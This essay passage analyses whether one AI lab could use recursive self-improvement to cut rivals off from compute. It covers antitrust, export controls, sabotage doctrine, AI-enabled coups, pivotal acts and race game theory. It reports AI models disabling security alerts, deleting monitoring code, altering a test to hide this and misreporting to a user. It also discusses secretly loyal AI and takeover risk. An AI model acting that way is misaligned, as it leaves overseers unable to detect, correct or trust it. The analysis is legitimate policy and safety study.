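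Google is best placed to attempt this. At the end of 2025 it had about 4 million H100-equivalents running, and DeepMind used well under half of them. If DeepMind reached RSI first, Google could give it more of those chips and decline to renew its competitors' contracts. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google would have to honour its existing contracts or pay for breaking them. Anthropic could still use chips from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, but it would lose one of its largest suppliers.

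The remaining method is sabotage, which doesn't rely on economic power. Software can destroy hardware. The Stuxnet worm wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009, and a lab with a large technical lead might be able to do the same to data centres. This would be a serious crime. Iran also replaced its centrifuges and carried on, so the leader would have to attack repeatedly to keep its rivals down, while the victims and their governments looked for the culprit.

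### Would antitrust law stop it?

American law forbids some of these methods but not the most obvious one, which is to win everyone's customers with far better AI. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market, but a company breaks it only if it has monopoly power and gained or kept that power by improperly shutting out competitors. Winning customers with a better product is not improper.

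The Supreme Court dealt with buying up an input in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007). Weyerhaeuser ran sawmills in the Pacific Northwest and bought about 65% of the region's alder logs. Ross-Simmons, a small competitor that went out of business, claimed that Weyerhaeuser had bid up the price of logs to ruin it. A jury agreed, and the award came to about $79 million after the trial court tripled it. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict. It held that a victim of predatory bidding must prove two things:

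1. The bidder paid so much for the input that it sold its own products below cost.
2. There was a dangerous probability that it would later recover the losses, by using its power as the dominant buyer to push the input's price down.

A lab that had achieved RSI would probably pass this test easily. If it earns four dollars from compute that costs it three, it isn't selling below cost, even if the price ruins others. The rule exists because high bids usually reflect healthy competition, and judges can't easily tell which ones are predatory. The rule fits Altman's scenario badly, because the leader would harm its rivals most when it least needed to take a loss.

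Hoarding chips would be riskier. Idle chips would earn nothing, and a court might count their cost against the products the leader sold. The leader would also struggle to explain why it wanted them.

Exclusive contracts are easier to challenge in court. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. A contract that stopped TSMC from serving other AI developers would be a more extreme case. The government can also challenge mergers before they close. In early 2022 Nvidia gave up trying to buy the chip designer Arm, two months after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal. Foreign regulators can block mergers too. Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the chipmaker NXP in 2018 because China did not approve it.

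The main weakness of antitrust enforcement here is that it is slow. The search case took nearly four years to reach a verdict and another year to reach a remedy. A judge can order a company to stop something while a case continues, but only if the other side shows early on that it is likely to win. If RSI gave one lab a decisive lead in a year, most antitrust cases would end too late. Merger law works faster because the parties must usually wait for permission, so a lab would find it more attractive to buy out a rival's cloud contracts than to buy the rival.

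### What governments could do

Governments can act much faster than courts, as the US government has already shown with Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day that the company had shut the models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

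In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, threatened to use export controls again on labs that don't cooperate with the government. The Information reported the threat in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* on the same day as the leak about Altman's talk. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) gives Michael's account of the June order. Michael said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model whose safeguards users had got around, and that it was under export controls within two hours.

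An order like this would disrupt the second step of Altman's scenario, because a lab that can't sell its AI has no income to buy chips with. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the June order was hard to sustain because similar models remained available elsewhere. If one lab were far ahead, there would be no similar models, so the government could enforce a ban more effectively. But it would also give up more by banning sales, and might prefer to take control of the lab.

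The US government could also take chips. Since 1950 the Defense Production Act has let presidents put government orders first and direct scarce materials where they think the country needs them. The president could use it to order chipmakers to keep supplying the leader's rivals. Other countries have similar powers over their own parts of the supply chain. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take charge of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, which left carmakers short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. Governments that went this far over cheap car parts would be unlikely to ignore a company buying up the world's AI chips.

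A government could also help the leading lab. The largest real case of compute denial is the United States' restriction on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. If the leading lab became the government's partner, it could gain from similar measures against its competitors at home and abroad. This is probably the most realistic way for one lab to cut the others off, because a state can order companies to hand over chips they already have. But the government would then decide who got compute, and it might not leave the lab in charge for long.

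### Would other countries sabotage the leader?

China would have its own reasons to stop an American lab from gaining control of advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

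They argue that a rival can't accept either outcome of such a bid. If it succeeds, the winner can dominate everyone else, and if the winner loses control of its AI, everyone may die. Sabotage is also fairly easy, because data centres are large and hard to hide. A state could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb them. Since every country would know this, none would dare to make such a bid.

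Critics doubt that the threat is as dependable as its nuclear counterpart. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), argued that states can't see each other's AI progress clearly and that an attack might only delay a project. Unlike a missile launch, RSI could begin inside a company without any outward sign. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals might have to act well before a dangerous threshold, because it could be too late by the time they had clear evidence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND worried that threats of preventive attack would make a crisis more dangerous. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence often works without exact red lines, because states are cautious when they are unsure what will provoke an attack.

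The critics are right that MAIM is an unreliable defence against a lab that pulls ahead in secret within weeks. It works better against Altman's scenario, in which the leader has to turn its technical lead into control of the chip supply. That would take years of enormous purchases, which would show up in prices, company accounts and satellite pictures of new data centres. Many of the chips would also come from Taiwan, where China has the most ways to interfere.

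## Is the scenario as terrible as Altman says?

Altman seems right that the scenario he described, in which one company takes control of advanced AI and answers to nobody, would be terrible. But his reasons don't show that stopping other people from building AI is always wrong, and both of the options he prefers would require the power to stop them.

### Altman's own reasons

Altman told his staff that people should stay in control of AI and that power over it should not be concentrated. He called these his two core principles in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z on 6 December 2026. According to a Chinese translation on the news site ifeng, he said that no single model, company or person should hold the power, and that there must be several frontier AI companies. He also said that who gets computing power matters more than whether models are open source. A company that took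 everyone else's chips would directly violate his principle against concentrating power.

In October, Altman had made a different argument against a single superintelligence in an interview with John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint. In a passage Parekh quotes, Altman says he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He argues that society is robust because many people work together and keep each other in check. He used to worry that AI would move away from this towards one central mind, but now hopes that AIs working in teams will check and compete with one another.

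He also thinks the industry has given people a bleak picture of a future with "no ability to have control, or choice". Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026) translates more of this part, in which Altman says people should not have to sit at home on a basic income while a small group within a few square miles of San Francisco decides everyone's future. OpenAI has its headquarters there, so he can't have meant only his competitors. In the a16z interview, he compared the industry's implicit offer, wealth in exchange for freedom, to life as a happy pet.

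The preference for a trillion AIs leaves open who should own them. One company could run them all, and if they were copies of one model, they might share the same faults. Altman's argument about society holds only if many people control the AIs. Under the third option, one company would control them all, however many there were.

His two principles can also conflict. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that some people are so nervous about AI escaping human control that they would give up a lot of liberty for safety. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. By December Altman wanted some restrictions himself, and *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that his confidence that nothing would go wrong after "full RSI" was "not super-high", and that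 there should be limits on how fast and how far it may go. Such limits mean little unless someone can enforce them on a lab that refuses, and whoever can do that has a great deal of power.

Altman also has an interest in the answer, since OpenAI would be one of the losers if another company won. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but people with no stake in OpenAI have reached the same conclusion.

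### Whose help would the winner need?

People who seize power have always needed others to help them, or at least to stand aside. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take over the government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, that AI could remove this need for cooperation. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, it no longer matters much whether those people refuse.

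They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- The head of a government, army or company replaces human staff with AI workers that are loyal to that person and not to the institution or the law.
- Somebody secretly trains an AI to serve them. If that AI helps to build its successors, it can pass the hidden loyalty on.
- A small group has sole use of AI that is far better than people at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

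The third of these is part of the "Eliezer plan" by definition, because only one company would have the most capable AI. RSI would also make the first more likely, because a company that had automated its own research would already have replaced many of the employees who might object.

OpenAI's history shows how much those employees matter. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The threat worked because the company was worth little without them. They could have used the same power to stop a chief executive. After RSI, a threat to resign would be much less effective.

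Employees can also warn outsiders, as someone did by telling The Information about Altman's talk. Doing so is already risky. Long reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for improperly sharing information with outside organisations, and that some of their colleagues privately doubted the company's safety commitments as a result. An AI worker that obeys only the chief executive would not talk to reporters.

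A company that owned nearly all the chips would still not have an army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that the most direct routes to a coup would be through armed forces that have come to rely on AI, or through the rapid production of new weapons. A government would have some time to notice either. But if only one company sold advanced AI, the government would have to use that company's AI for its own defence and intelligence work, and so would depend on the company it was trying to supervise.

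The paper also proposes that several independent parties have access to the strongest systems, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup. The "Eliezer plan" rules out the first safeguard. The winner could still adopt the other two, but nobody else would have a comparable AI to check whether it had done so.

### What if the winner's AI is misaligned?

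Supporters of a single winner usually assume that it would use its lead to make AI safe. If it failed, it would already have cut off the labs best placed to notice. Rival labs test each other's released models, publish research on how models fail, and have AI that could help contain a dangerous system. They could do little of this without compute.

Two accidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show why a company may need outside checks. Huxiu's article on the staff talk describes them, based on OpenAI's published incident report. On 3 October, GPT-6.1 Sol was helping researchers repair an evaluation process. Someone had told it not to send Slack messages, and it wrongly applied this to security alerts and switched off the automatic notifications. Three days later, GPT-6 Astra removed some monitoring code while editing a program, changed the test that would have shown the monitoring was missing,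 and then gave its user answers that didn't match what it had done.

OpenAI rated neither incident at its highest severity level and admitted that it had no satisfactory explanation. The models may only have been too persistent in trying to finish their tasks. But a company that relied on its own AI to check its AI could miss this kind of failure.

On the other hand, a winner with no rivals close behind could spend months studying a model like Astra before using it for anything important. This is perhaps the only good safety argument for the third option. It depends on the company being willing to wait, even though it would lose income and its own AI might report that everything was fine.

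### Does planning such an act make the race worse?

Andrew Critch, a Berkeley AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a plan to stop everyone else can do harm long before anyone can carry it out. He asked readers to imagine an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. By force he meant methods that violate property rights or norms of public communication, such as hacking rivals' computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, or threatening the rivals until they gave up.

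Critch thought this plan would damage the institution pursuing it. The institution would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. They would find it hard to work in good faith with other labs, and the other labs would stop wanting to work with them. The "us against the world" attitude would also cause trouble internally as the staff grew, because new people would disagree and others would leave for the organisations the plan was aimed at.

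Buying up chips doesn't violate anyone's property rights, so the milder version of Altman's scenario falls outside Critch's definition. But it would affect rivals in much the same way, because a lab that expects a competitor to take its compute has strong reasons to hurry, hide its progress and reserve more chips than it needs.

Fear of a single winner has already intensified the race. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He said they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis might create one. Nobody had shown that Hassabis intended this, and his proposal for a CERN-like institution suggests otherwise. The suspicion still helped motivate a second lab, OpenAI, which became one of DeepMind's strongest competitors.

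Critch preferred to spread the work among many institutions. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argued that many participants could together bring about a decisive improvement in the world without any one of them taking a decisive action. For example, AI developers could provide evidence and monitoring tools that help governments regulate hardware.

Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that the labs are racing for money and prestige anyway, so one more reason to race may not matter much. They could also say that some pivotal acts, such as copying human researchers onto computers, threaten nobody, so a lab could plan one without alarming its rivals. And they could argue that good relations among careful labs don't stop a careless one, which is the problem a pivotal act is meant to solve.

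The last reply is the best, but it doesn't answer Critch. If the careful labs can't stop the careless one by themselves, they need governments to do it, and governments are unlikely to trust a lab they suspect of planning to overpower everyone. A lab could keep its plan secret, but then a leak would do even more damage. Critch's argument is therefore strong against any lab that adopts the plan while others can still respond. It has less force if a lab gets a decisive lead by accident and only then decides how to use it, because by then its intentions can no longer speed up the race.

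### Does one act have to be decisive?

Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, accepted much of Yudkowsky's case about the danger but called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he gave three ways aligned AI could reduce the risk without a single decisive act. Two of them, speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the danger convincingly, resemble Ngo's suggestions from 2021. The third is to use up what he called "free energy", the easy opportunities that a dangerous AI would otherwise exploit to grow very fast.

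Unpatched software is one such opportunity. In October 2026 AI models helped find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Altman told Collison that the first day after the flaws became public went much better than his worst fears, though he would not yet declare victory. According to Huxiu, he said that some companies had taken their services offline for an hour, used a model to scan and repair them, and restarted them. These repairs would have left fewer ways in for a hostile AI that arrived a month later, and they did not require any lab to stop another.

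Christiano also argued that a lab strong enough to carry out a pivotal act by restricting everyone's computers would be strong enough to impose a new world order, and that governments would be right to treat it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a lab to take over covertly, how effectively governments would respond, and how toxic such a plan was. He thought ordinary political influence would need unusual luck to succeed, but that it was much more likely to work than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chances implied.

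Christiano considered the alternative risky. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether many partial measures can add up to safety.

The replies mostly concern speed. Gradual defences work only if the defenders finish first, and Altman's December interview gives a good example of how they might not. Nobody has ever proved that today's encryption is secure; people just haven't found a way to break it. In the ifeng translation, Ben Horowitz, one of the interviewers, says that replacing it would be fine given enough time, but that the consequences would be serious if AI broke the old system before the new one was ready. Altman added that machines develop on machine time while people still operate on human time.

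In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized the hope that AIs will keep other AIs in check. He compared it to creating another monster to fight Godzilla, which would leave people living with two monsters. Neither this objection nor Yudkowsky's prediction that superintelligences would cooperate against humanity applies to AI that is really aligned, but nobody can yet tell for sure which AI that is. Altman told Collison that watching a model's written reasoning and internal activity would help only up to a point, after which developers would have to be highly confident that the model was aligned.

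Defenders of Yudkowsky's view have also argued that evidence of danger doesn't move governments. They often cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and which governments had not banned even after the COVID-19 pandemic. That example is weaker now, because in May 2025 the US government suspended federal funding for the most dangerous kinds of this research. But the suspension came more than five years after the pandemic began and covered only US federal funding, so both sides can cite it.

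On balance, Christiano's gradual picture is convincing for the AI of 2026, because defenders have so far had time to respond. Whether it stays convincing depends on how fast takeoff is.

### Bostrom's case for someone in control

Nick Bostrom has made the best-developed argument for giving one actor the power to stop the rest. His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It need not be a tyranny, and Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dominant AI, and a set of effectively enforced global norms.

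A singleton could solve problems that competitors can't solve separately. Each lab might prefer a slower race, but none gains by slowing down alone. Someone who can bind all the labs at once can end the race without making any one of them the loser. Bostrom also saw that if a singleton goes bad, there is nowhere else for things to go better.

He developed the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argued that if people could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, one person after another would have used one, and no city would have been safe.

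His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone rejects.
2. There is no reliable way to solve serious coordination problems between states.
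3. People's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use a destructive technology, even at great cost to themselves.

If advanced AI is a black ball, it doesn't help much that most labs are careful. Bostrom considered it impractical to change everyone's motives or to halt technology, so the main remedies are very effective policing and global governance. He discussed a surveillance system in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and acknowledged that such powers could serve a despot. He did not claim the hypothesis was true, but thought it would be reckless to assume it was false.

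This is a serious argument for somebody to deny others compute, but a much weaker one for a company to do it. A treaty with effective enforcement would also count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and it would satisfy his argument at least as well. In *Superintelligence* he also proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In 2025 he suggested that companies might still build it, provided that investors all over the world could own shares and governments set the rules. A company that had cut off everyone else's compute would not need to accept such conditions.

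### Is one lab safer than five?

Altman thinks several competing developers are a protection, while Bostrom's black ball makes each of them an additional danger. A simple calculation shows what their disagreement depends on. Suppose each lab's AI has the same chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for one lab, and for five labs under three assumptions about how many must fail to cause it:

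| Chance that a given lab's AI fails | One lab | Five labs, one failure is enough | Five labs, at least three must fail | Five labs, all must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |

Competition is far more dangerous than monopoly if one bad AI can destroy a world with four good ones in it, but usually far safer if the good ones can contain the bad one. Yudkowsky thinks the bad AI can destroy that world, while Altman seems closer to thinking the good ones can contain it. Nobody can test which view is right without letting a very capable AI go wrong.

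Real labs don't fail independently, because they use similar methods, hire each other's researchers and would probably overlook the same problems. The more their failures coincide, the closer all the figures for five labs get to the figure for one. That weakens both the case for competition as a safeguard and the case against it.

The labs' failure rate also depends on who is racing. Suppose five hurried labs each have a 20% chance of failure, and a monopolist with time to spare could reduce its own to 5%. The monopoly would be much safer than the race if one failure were enough to cause a catastrophe, and about as safe if it took three. If inspectors could reduce all five labs' chances to 5%, the risk of catastrophe would be 23% in the first case and close to zero in the second. So an inspectorate could provide much of the benefit of patience without giving one company all the power, except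 in the first case, which is the one Yudkowsky fears most.

### Is the wrong in taking the chips?

Suppose the winner outbids its rivals instead of hacking them. Chipmakers agree to sell, customers agree to buy, and nobody breaks a contract. Some people would say that any result is then fair. The philosopher Robert Nozick came close to this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends whatever distribution of property results from free exchange, provided people originally acquired the property justly.

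Yet even Nozick held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. He also thought that buying all the world's drinking water would be as wrong as appropriating it. But he thought a medical researcher who invents a new drug may refuse to sell it, because the researcher deprives nobody of anything they would otherwise have had.

In Altman's scenario, the lab resembles the researcher when it achieves RSI and keeps its methods secret, but it resembles the owner of the water hole when it buys all the chips, because the chips would have existed without it. The comparison is imperfect because people can live without GPUs, and the winner might sell them AI services so cheaply that most of them ended up richer.

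They would still depend on its goodwill. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree whenever somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens, so a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. Altman makes much the same point in his remark about happy pets, which explains why a promise to share the wealth would not remove his objection.

This objection is to unaccountable power. It doesn't rule out denying people compute, which the inspectorate Altman prefers would also have to do. His 2023 essay with Brockman and Sutskever suggested tracking compute and energy use to find the most advanced projects. Huxiu points out that Altman didn't say at the staff meeting whether the inspectors could delay a release, enter a lab, see unreleased models or compel a company to cooperate with an audit.

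An inspectorate can do little without some such powers. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't stop one itself. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. To avoid the same result, an AI inspectorate would need governments ready to cut off a lab's chips or electricity. Even the milder American standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up has caused disagreement among them over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others, Long reports.

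A merged lab would also have to block rivals. CERN doesn't prevent anyone from building another particle accelerator, but a CERN for AI would not end the race if anyone could start a competing lab. Huxiu's article adds that a merger would move the struggle for power from the market into the institution, where Google and OpenAI would have to agree on who was in charge.

All three options therefore need someone who can say no and make it stick. They differ in who that is and what happens afterwards:

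| | International inspectorate | Merged lab | Single winning company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent does it need? | governments that join, and through them the companies | the participating companies and governments | suppliers and investors, but not rivals or the public |
| Who can overrule it? | member governments, and courts where the rules allow | member governments | its board and owners, for as long as it still needs them |
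| Can others undo it? | yes, by changing the rules or leaving | with difficulty, because the separate teams are gone | only if the company lets them |
| What if the controller errs? | several labs still have the knowledge and AI to notice | members may notice from inside, but few outsiders can check | perhaps nobody can notice or respond |

The inspectorate comes out best in every row, but it has more problems than the table suggests. Two or three powerful governments would probably write the rules and impose them on everyone else. Citizens of a dictatorship would not have consented. A veto that protects each government from abuse would also protect one that was cheating. Being easy to undo is also a weakness if the danger is permanent, because a treaty that any member can leave with a few months' notice might last only until somebody thought they could win.

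The merged lab is more like the single winner than its friendlier name suggests. Davidson and Hadshar leaned against a related proposal in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate power. Governments could reduce the problem by sharing control of the lab, but they would have to do so before it became powerful, while they still had leverage.

### Could the winner hand the power over?

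A company might accept all this and still say it would use its lead only briefly. It would stop the race, help governments set up an inspectorate, and then give up control. This would be the most defensible version of the third option, and it resembles the temporary pivotal act that Yudkowsky had in mind.

The United States was in a somewhat similar position after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan, then tested its own bomb in 1949. Each side had understandable reasons not to go first. The United States was also unwilling to go to war to keep its monopoly, as some people at the time recommended.

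An AI company would find it even harder to make a credible promise. Its rivals could not check what its AI could do, and no court could enforce the promise once the company was strong enough to ignore court rulings. The company's leaders might mean the promise in 2026 but change their minds when they saw how the inspectorate was turning out. A promised handover would be believable only if outsiders already had power over the company, such as control over its access to chips or the ability to shut down its models. The third step of Altman's scenario is designed to leave outsiders with as little of this power as possible.

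### When would the third option be worth it?

Some people would accept even an unaccountable company if the alternative were extinction. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and life under the winning company is worth *m*. If *s* is the chance that the company keeps its AI aligned and *q* is the chance that things go well without a single winner, the third option is better only if *s* × *m* is greater than *q*.

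Suppose *s* is 50% and *m* is 0.4, because people would be alive and comfortable but permanently powerless. Then the third option would be better only if the chance of a good future by any other route, including treaties and muddling through, were below 20%. If the company were cruel, *m* could be negative, meaning extinction would be less bad.

Yudkowsky thinks *q* is low unless governments stop everyone, but he also thinks *s* is close to zero, so the company would gain almost nothing by winning. Christiano's estimates make *q* too high for the trade to be attractive. Altman appears to put *m* very low. The third option appeals only to somebody who expects one company to align its AI during a race and everyone else to fail even with help from governments. Someone could believe both, but people are most likely to believe them about the company they work for.

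## Are the leading labs heading toward it anyway?

The leading labs are heading toward RSI, the first step of the scenario, but there is little public evidence that any of them is preparing to cut off the others. That is only partly reassuring, because a lab can sincerely dislike having a single winner and still decide that it must not fall behind. If every lab decides this, the race may produce a single winner even though none of them wanted one.

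### The race as a two-player game

Suppose two equally matched labs must each choose whether to race or to pace themselves, which means slowing down enough to make their AI safe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pace, 30% if one races and 40% if both race. A race that doesn't end in catastrophe leaves one winner, and if both labs race, each is equally likely to win. Each lab values a catastrophe at 0, losing the race at 2, and a future the two labs share at 10.

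The labs may differ in how much they want to win alone. An ambitious lab values winning alone at 16, while a reluctant lab values it at 8 because it would prefer to share, though it would still much rather win than lose. The table shows the average payoff for each kind of lab. For example, an ambitious lab that races alone has a 70% chance of getting 16, so its average payoff is 11.2.

| | Ambitious lab | Reluctant lab |
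|---|---|---|
| Both labs pace | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| This lab races, its rival paces | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| This lab paces, its rival races | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Both labs race | 5.4 | 3.0 |

Two ambitious labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether the other races or paces, so both will race and get a payoff of 5.4 each, although they would have got 9 each if both had paced.

A reluctant lab has no reason to race first, but it will race if it expects its rival to, because racing is then worth 3.0 to it and pacing only 1.4. Two reluctant labs can therefore end up in a race with a 40% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance of a single winner. Avoiding this doesn't take much trust, because with these numbers a reluctant lab should pace if it thinks there is more than a 32% chance that its rival will pace too.

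Altman describes his lab as reluctant, and even a reluctant lab would tell its staff that it couldn't cede ground if it expected others to race. But an ambitious lab would also have good reason to call itself reluctant, so each company's public statements do little to reassure the others.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the real race involves more than two labs. The assumption that it must end with one winner is especially doubtful, since rivals have usually caught up within months. But labs will race even if they only think a lead might be decisive.

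### What would change the result

If an ambitious lab valued winning alone at less than about 12.9, it would no longer gain by racing against a rival that paced. Governments could lower that value by making the winner share its profits or its technology. It is also lower when a lead is hard to keep.

Verification would help even if the prize stayed the same. Suppose each lab promises to pace for as long as the other does, and can return to racing on equal terms if it catches the other cheating in time. A lab that cheats undetected still has an expected payoff of 11.2, but one that is caught has an expected payoff of only 5.4. Each lab then does better by keeping its promise if the chance of detection is above 38%. Inspectors could miss some cheating and still deter it, but they would have to work quickly, because RSI might turn a hidden head start into a decisive lead within weeks.

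Binding rules would work by penalizing labs that race. A penalty worth more than 2.2 would keep an ambitious lab from racing first, and one worth more than 4 would make pacing the better choice whatever its rival did. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalties would have to be twice as large. They would also have to take effect before the race was over, since a lab that had won might be able to ignore them.

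Greater fear of AI would do less to prevent a race than one might expect. If an ambitious lab put the risk of catastrophe at 45% instead of 30% if it raced alone, it would not want to start a race. But it would still join one that its rival had started, unless it thought that joining would make things far worse.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

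The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and the company does not appear to have formally withdrawn its promise to step aside. But it has stopped emphasising that promise. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April no longer include stepping aside. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said five core principles guide its work, the first being democratisation.

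The promise was always easy to avoid, because the charter lets only OpenAI decide which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are to AGI. Someone could argue that Anthropic already qualifies, since it was founded to build AI safely and thinks its systems may be able to do the work of whole research teams as soon as early 2027. OpenAI could reply that the two companies' public models are about equally good, so Anthropic isn't clearly ahead.

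Keeping the promise would not necessarily prevent a single winner either. It would end one contest but leave one project with the staff and computing power of two. The charter separately commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But the same charter also gives OpenAI a reason to race, because it says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence.

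In an April 2026 blog post that Euronews quotes, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This proposal fits his objection to the third option, but it gives OpenAI no reason to let a competitor get ahead.

### The 2022 email

Altman has privately considered how to hold back competitors. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, he said he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability AI or anyone else did. He wrote that the release discourages others from releasing similar models and "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the passage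 on his blog.

The email is evidence that Altman saw weakening possible rivals as an advantage, even when the stated subject was openness. Young AI companies spend much of their funding on compute, so one that can't raise money can't buy many chips. But OpenAI would have weakened them by giving away an older product, a common software industry tactic that leaves users better off. The release also would not have hurt a rival as rich as Google. OpenAI did not release an open language model of this kind until August 2025, nearly three years later.

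### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Anthropic's reason for building frontier AI is that other companies will build it anyway, and a careful company at the front can change how they do it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its practices attract talented people whom other companies also want to hire. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

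Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He admits a tension, because leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Outsiders can't easily check how large those sacrifices were. Amodei's argument also depends on Anthropic doing more to make the other labs cautious than to make them hurry, and nobody has measured either effect.

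Anthropic changed its safety commitments because of competition, following the same reasoning as the reluctant lab in the example. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy that replaced the pledge in February 2026, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore recommended some measures for the whole industry but would not commit to following them alone.

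Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists several, including safeguards to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. None of the promises GovAI lists would stop Anthropic from reaching recursive self-improvement (RSI). If its models reach the threshold for automated research, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap.

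TIME reported in February that Anthropic would also delay development if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This would restrain a winning lab, but Anthropic itself would decide whether the two conditions were met.

### Amodei's case for pacing

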